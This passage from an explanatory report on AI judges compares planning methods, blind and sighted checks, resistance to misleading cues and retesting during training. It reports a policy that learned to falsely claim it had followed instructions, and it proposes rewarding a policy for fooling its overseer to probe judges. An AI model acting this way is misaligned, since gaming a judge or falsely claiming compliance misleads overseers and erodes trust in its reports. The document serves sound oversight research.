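4. The model learned to imitate successful attempts. It then learned from pairs of attempts, one successful and one not, to make the successful one more likely.
5. The researchers repeated the pair training with new requests and with plans from the partly trained judge.

The reward depends only on the verdict, so a bad plan can be rewarded if the verdict is right. In one example, the task was to give a restaurant's name and type from a text about "a French pub called The Phoenix". EvalPlanner's plan gave the expected type as "French pub", and the judge marked both answers down for writing "pub", though "French" more likely describes the food. The judge still chose the right answer because the other one had added the location and price, so the training rule would count this as a success.

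The pair training also does not directly teach the judge which plans are better. In Saha and colleagues' pairs, both attempts follow the same plan, so the plan's probability cancels out when the method compares them. Plans can still improve through imitation, because a plan that often leads to the right verdict appears in more of the successful attempts.

The model planned without seeing the answers only when it wrote EvalPlanner's first training examples. The plans for the second round of training came from a judge that had both answers in its prompt. In use, EvalPlanner also has both answers in its prompt before it starts planning.

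On RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two answers, training raised a 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 84.0% to 93.9%. In a smaller experiment, accuracy was 86.2% when the model learned to give only a verdict, 86.8% when it imitated plans and their application, and 90.5% after pair training. The researchers didn't compare plans written without seeing the answers to plans written after seeing them, so these gains don't show that withholding the answers helped.

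*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train judges on the same answer pairs, again rewarding a correct verdict. Telling an 8-billion-parameter judge to plan first changed its scores on six measures by at most 2.3 points, raising three and lowering three. Without that instruction, the judge often wrote criteria and reference answers anyway. It could see both answers whether or not it was told to plan.

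### Matching the training to the view

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, trained a model that writes its rubric without seeing any answers, in training and in use. A stronger teacher model wrote example rubrics from the task alone, then scored a preferred and a rejected answer in separate prompts. Liu and Wang used the known preference only to decide which examples to discard. They discarded about 27%, mostly because the teacher had scored the rejected answer higher.

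They restricted the teacher's view because a student model can reproduce reasoning only from information it has. Suppose a teacher reads an answer that cites a fake study, then adds a criterion against fake studies. A student that sees only the task can learn that such criteria exist, but not when an answer needs one. Other projects accept this mismatch between what the teacher and student see, or try to exploit it. *CDRRM* (2026), for example, trains its rubric writer on criteria that a teacher derived by comparing answers.

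Liu and Wang's rubrics matched expert rubrics better than those from two other systems trained on comparisons. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, they scored 32 for chat and 46 for instruction-following, while the better of the other two systems scored 24 and 35. The result doesn't isolate the effect of matching the view, because the systems differed in other ways and the experts also worked from the task alone, which favours Liu and Wang's method.

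Further training on verdicts made the rubrics worse by this measure. The researchers rewarded the rubric writer when its rubric led the judge to score the preferred answer higher. Average accuracy over 11 tests rose from 68.1% to 69.1%, but the match with expert rubrics fell to 27 and 38. The rubrics named firm requirements, such as answering entirely in Spanish, less often and general qualities, such as accuracy, more often. A designer who wants a usable blind plan should therefore score the plan as well as the verdict.

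None of these projects randomly varied what the judge could see during training, and the idea is still only a proposal. A designer could remove the policy's reasoning from half of the training cases, state in each prompt what is missing, and reward correct verdicts as usual. One judge could then work at several levels of access, though it might do worse at each level than a judge trained for that level alone. It would learn to resist persuasive explanations only if some of the explanations it saw in training were misleading.

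### Rewarding verdicts that stay the same

Developers have tried rewarding judges for reaching the same verdict when something irrelevant changes, such as the order of the answers. Whitehouse and colleagues rewarded one version of their judge only if it chose correctly with the answers in both orders. On a benchmark with checkable answers, the share of verdicts that changed with the order fell from 37% to 29%, and the share that were right in both orders rose from 39% to 44%.

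Their rule requires the verdict to be correct, which matters because a judge that accepts everything is perfectly consistent. *FairJudge* (2026) rewards agreement between different ways of judging the same answers, such as scoring each one and comparing them. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) trained a judge to make its verdict on a set of rules match its verdicts on the separate rules, and inconsistency on new cases fell from 71% to 38%. The paper notes that training the separate verdicts to match the overall one would be equally valid, since consistency alone can't show which of two conflicting verdicts was right.

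Developers can also train an overseer to ignore irrelevant information. Brown and colleagues argue that more tools or a larger model won't stop judges from deferring to false notes, and that developers will have to address that deference directly. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, trained judges on answer pairs with misleading cues, such as invented citations or a claim that 90% of people prefer one answer. Before this training, the cues overturned 27% of a 7-billion-parameter judge's correct verdicts. Training with the cues cut this to 11%, while the same training without them cut it to 21%.

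The judge may have learned to count the cues against an answer instead of ignoring them, because in training they mostly favoured the worse answer. After training, it was right 77% of the time with cues present and 72% without them, but a judge that ignored the cues should score about the same either way. If it now treats a citation as a bad sign, it will mark down good answers with real citations. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) therefore tests judges with some cues on the better answer and some on the worse one.

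Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, avoided this problem by making the cue right half the time. A 4-billion-parameter model answered multiple-choice questions while its prompt claimed that most people chose a particular option. The model earned 1 point for a right answer, plus *a* points if the claim was wrong. It lost *a* points for following a wrong claim and *b* points for answering wrongly when the claim was right.

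The balance between *a* and *b* affects what the model learns to do when it is unsure. Suppose there are two options and the model has no idea which is right. Following the claim earns (1 − *a*)/2 on average, and going against it earns (1 + *a* − *b*)/2. These are equal only if *b* is twice *a*. If *a* and *b* are both 0.5, following the claim earns 0.25 and going against it earns 0.5, so the model learns to go against the claim.

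Accuracy with misleading cues rose from 70% to 83% on subjects the model hadn't trained on. Training on claims about the majority also made it more resistant to irrelevant text. But some of the improvement came from the model getting better at answering questions in general. On 246 validation questions, accuracy rose by 15 points with no cue and by only 5 with a misleading majority claim. The model was also answering questions rather than judging a policy's work.

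A designer should measure how much irrelevant text sways a judge before training the judge to ignore it. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports that irrelevant text barely affected most safety judges, while relevant context consistently helped on one of two datasets. A judge that learns to ignore everything around the work would lose that help.

### Comparing blind, sighted and sequential checks

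A designer can compare levels of access on work whose faults she already knows:

1. Collect faulty and sound work from the policy that the judge will oversee. Faults that came to light later are the most realistic, and planted ones can cover rare kinds.
2. Choose which part of the check to vary, such as the criteria and expected answers, and let the sequential judge revise that part after reading the work.
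3. Give an AI judge every item in every condition, with a fresh prompt each time. A person will remember an item, so assign each item to her in only one condition, at random, and have her work in all three.
4. Give every condition the same time or compute.
5. Score faulty and sound work separately, and record flips and costs.
6. Compare the results with simply accepting everything the policy does.

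Equal compute matters because a judge benefits from thinking longer regardless of what it sees. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning before the verdict raised a small judge's accuracy by 10.5 points with 1.8 times the compute. Adding seven worked examples to the prompt raised it by 4.5 points with 8.2 times the compute. A sequential judge that writes twice as much as a sighted one could score higher for that reason alone.

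Any example verdicts in the prompts should also be balanced and the same in every condition. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), examples that mostly showed acceptance raised a judge's acceptance rate to 20 to 30 points above that of human judges, while examples skewed equally towards rejection had no such effect. A judge like this would miss more faults but reject sound work less often, and a single accuracy figure could hide both changes.

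The judge's training can bias the comparison too. A judge trained only on full transcripts may do badly in a blind condition because the prompt is unfamiliar. To avoid this, the designer can use a judge with no special training, or train a separate judge for each condition using the same cases.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an AI judge checks 200 faulty and 200 sound pieces of work in each condition. In real use, 100 of every 1,000 pieces are faulty. Each check costs $1, and each rejected piece goes to a person who charges $10 to review it. All the figures in the table are invented.

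| Condition | Faulty work caught, of 200 | Sound work rejected, of 200 | Right verdicts in real use, of 1,000 | Cost per fault found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 0 | 900 | None found |
| Blind | 120 | 16 | 888 | $39 |
| Sighted | 140 | 36 | 808 | $47 |
| Sequential | 136 | 20 | 878 | $38 |

Overall accuracy is a poor way to choose a judge, because accepting everything gives the most correct verdicts but catches no faults. In 1,000 real cases, the sighted judge catches 10 more faults than the blind one but wrongly rejects 90 more sound pieces of work. It is the better choice only if missing a fault does more than nine times as much harm as a wrong rejection. The sequential judge catches 8 more faults than the blind one but makes 18 more wrong rejections, so it is better than the blind one only if missing a fault does more than 2.25 times as much harm as a wrong rejection.

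The sequential judge also gives one verdict from its planned checks and another after reading the work, so the designer can count how often the verdict changes. Suppose the first verdict is right on 298 of the 400 pieces. After reading the work, the judge gets 14 of those wrong and corrects 32 of the other 102, so 316 final verdicts are right. The designer should also repeat some checks without giving the judge new information, because an AI judge sometimes changes its verdict by chance.

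Cues can turn an overseer's right verdicts wrong and its wrong verdicts right, and both changes matter. Zhou and colleagues tested two reward models that each judged 83% of 3,004 answer pairs correctly without cues, but cues affected them differently. In one model, cues turned 288 right verdicts wrong and 243 wrong verdicts right, a net loss of 45 that could be due to chance. In the other, they turned 588 right verdicts wrong and 161 wrong verdicts right, a net loss of 427.

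### How many items the test needs

Suppose one condition catches 60% of faults and another 70%. A common standard is 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, with a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. If each condition gets different items, the number of faulty items in each group is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ (0.7 − 0.6)² = 7.84 × 0.45 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 353.

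The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% risk and the 80% power. Two groups need about 700 faulty items, and a useful estimate of false alarms needs a similar number of sound items.

Testing both judges on the same items reduces the number of faulty items needed, because items that both catch or both miss no longer add noise. Suppose both judges catch 55% of the faults, the sighted judge alone catches another 15%, the blind judge alone catches another 5%, and both miss 25%. The detection rates are still 70% for the sighted judge and 60% for the blind one, but about 155 faulty items are now enough. If the two judges' successes were unrelated, the designer would need about 360. She would then run as many checks as with separate groups, but would have to find only half as many faulty items.

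McNemar's test, which Zhou and colleagues use for flips, compares the two kinds of disagreement. Of the 200 faulty items in the example, the sighted judge alone catches 30 and the blind judge alone catches 10. The test statistic is (|30 − 10| − 1)² ÷ (30 + 10), or about 9. Values above 3.84 would arise less than 5% of the time if neither judge were better. The sighted and sequential judges' counts, 140 and 136, are too close to show which judge is better with only 200 items.

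### Retesting after the policy has trained

A test on a fixed set of outputs measures how well the judge detects the policy's current faults, but training the policy against the judge changes those faults. Suppose 70 of a policy's 100 faults are wrong totals, which the judge always catches, and 30 are misread sources, which it never catches. The judge's detection rate is 70%. If training removes the wrong totals, the policy has improved, but the judge now catches none of the remaining faults, even though its rate on the old test set would still be 70%.

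Liu and Wang trained policies with several judges and averaged each policy's results over tests of instruction-following and chat. One rival judge, Rubric-ARM, raised the policy's average from 53.9 to 55.5 when it only picked the best and worst of eight answers the policy had already written. When the policy kept writing new answers and learning from Rubric-ARM's verdicts on them, the average fell to 51.8. Another rival judge was less accurate than Rubric-ARM on the fixed benchmarks, but the policy trained with it in this second way reached 55.1.

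The policy trained on Rubric-ARM's verdicts learned to claim that it had followed instructions. On 541 prompts with checkable instructions, the number of answers making this claim rose from 1 before training to 56 after, while the share of prompts on which the policy followed every instruction fell from 72% to 63%. Liu and Wang's own judge can run a program to count words or letters, and a claim of compliance doesn't change the count.

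A designer should therefore repeat the comparison during training with fresh outputs. A *reference overseer*, such as an expert with more time or better information, labels a random sample that includes work the judge accepted. The designer should not train the policy on those labels, or it may learn to satisfy the reference overseer too. The designer also needs to train a separate copy of the policy for each level of access, from the same starting point. Training only against a sighted judge gives a policy practice at passing sighted checks but not blind ones, so comparing judges on its outputs would make the blind judge look too good.

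The same retest can show whether a warning helps the judge catch more of the trained policy's tricks or just leads it to reject more sound work. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), for example, the judge's prompt includes an instruction to check whether the answer is "adversarially crafted to achieve a high score".

A stricter proposal is to reward a policy for fooling the overseer. The policy receives the overseer's score plus a bonus proportional to how far that score exceeds the reference overseer's. If the bonus is half the gap, an answer that the overseer scores at 9 and the reference overseer scores at 4 earns 11.5. When the two scores agree, there is no bonus, so an answer that both score at 9 earns 9, as in ordinary training.

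If the overseer's verdicts stay accurate against this policy, the designer has better evidence than an ordinary test can give. A more capable policy might still find a weakness that this one missed, so the test should include a deliberately weak overseer to confirm that the training can produce deception at all. The method works only on tasks where a good reference overseer exists, and the resulting policy should not be used outside the test.

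### Signs of a badly chosen level of access

An overseer that often agrees with the policy when the policy's work is faulty is a warning sign. Access isn't always the cause, so the designer should compare judges that see the work first with judges that don't before changing anything.

| Sign | Likely problem | First change to try |
|---|---|---|
| The sighted judge accepts far more faulty work than the blind one | The policy's answer or explanation is misleading the judge | Have the judge record its own answer before it sees the policy's |
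| The blind judge rejects much more sound work than the sighted one | The criteria or expected answers exclude good alternatives | Let the judge revise them after reading the work, with a reason for each change |
| Both judges miss the same faults | They lack knowledge or share the policy's errors | Use a different judge or an outside source of facts |
| The judge catches as many faults without the policy's reasoning | The reasoning adds cost and a chance to persuade | Withhold it, then test again after the next round of training |
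| The judge's scores rise during training while the reference overseer's fall | The policy is exploiting what the judge sees or fails to see | Stop training and compare the levels of access again |
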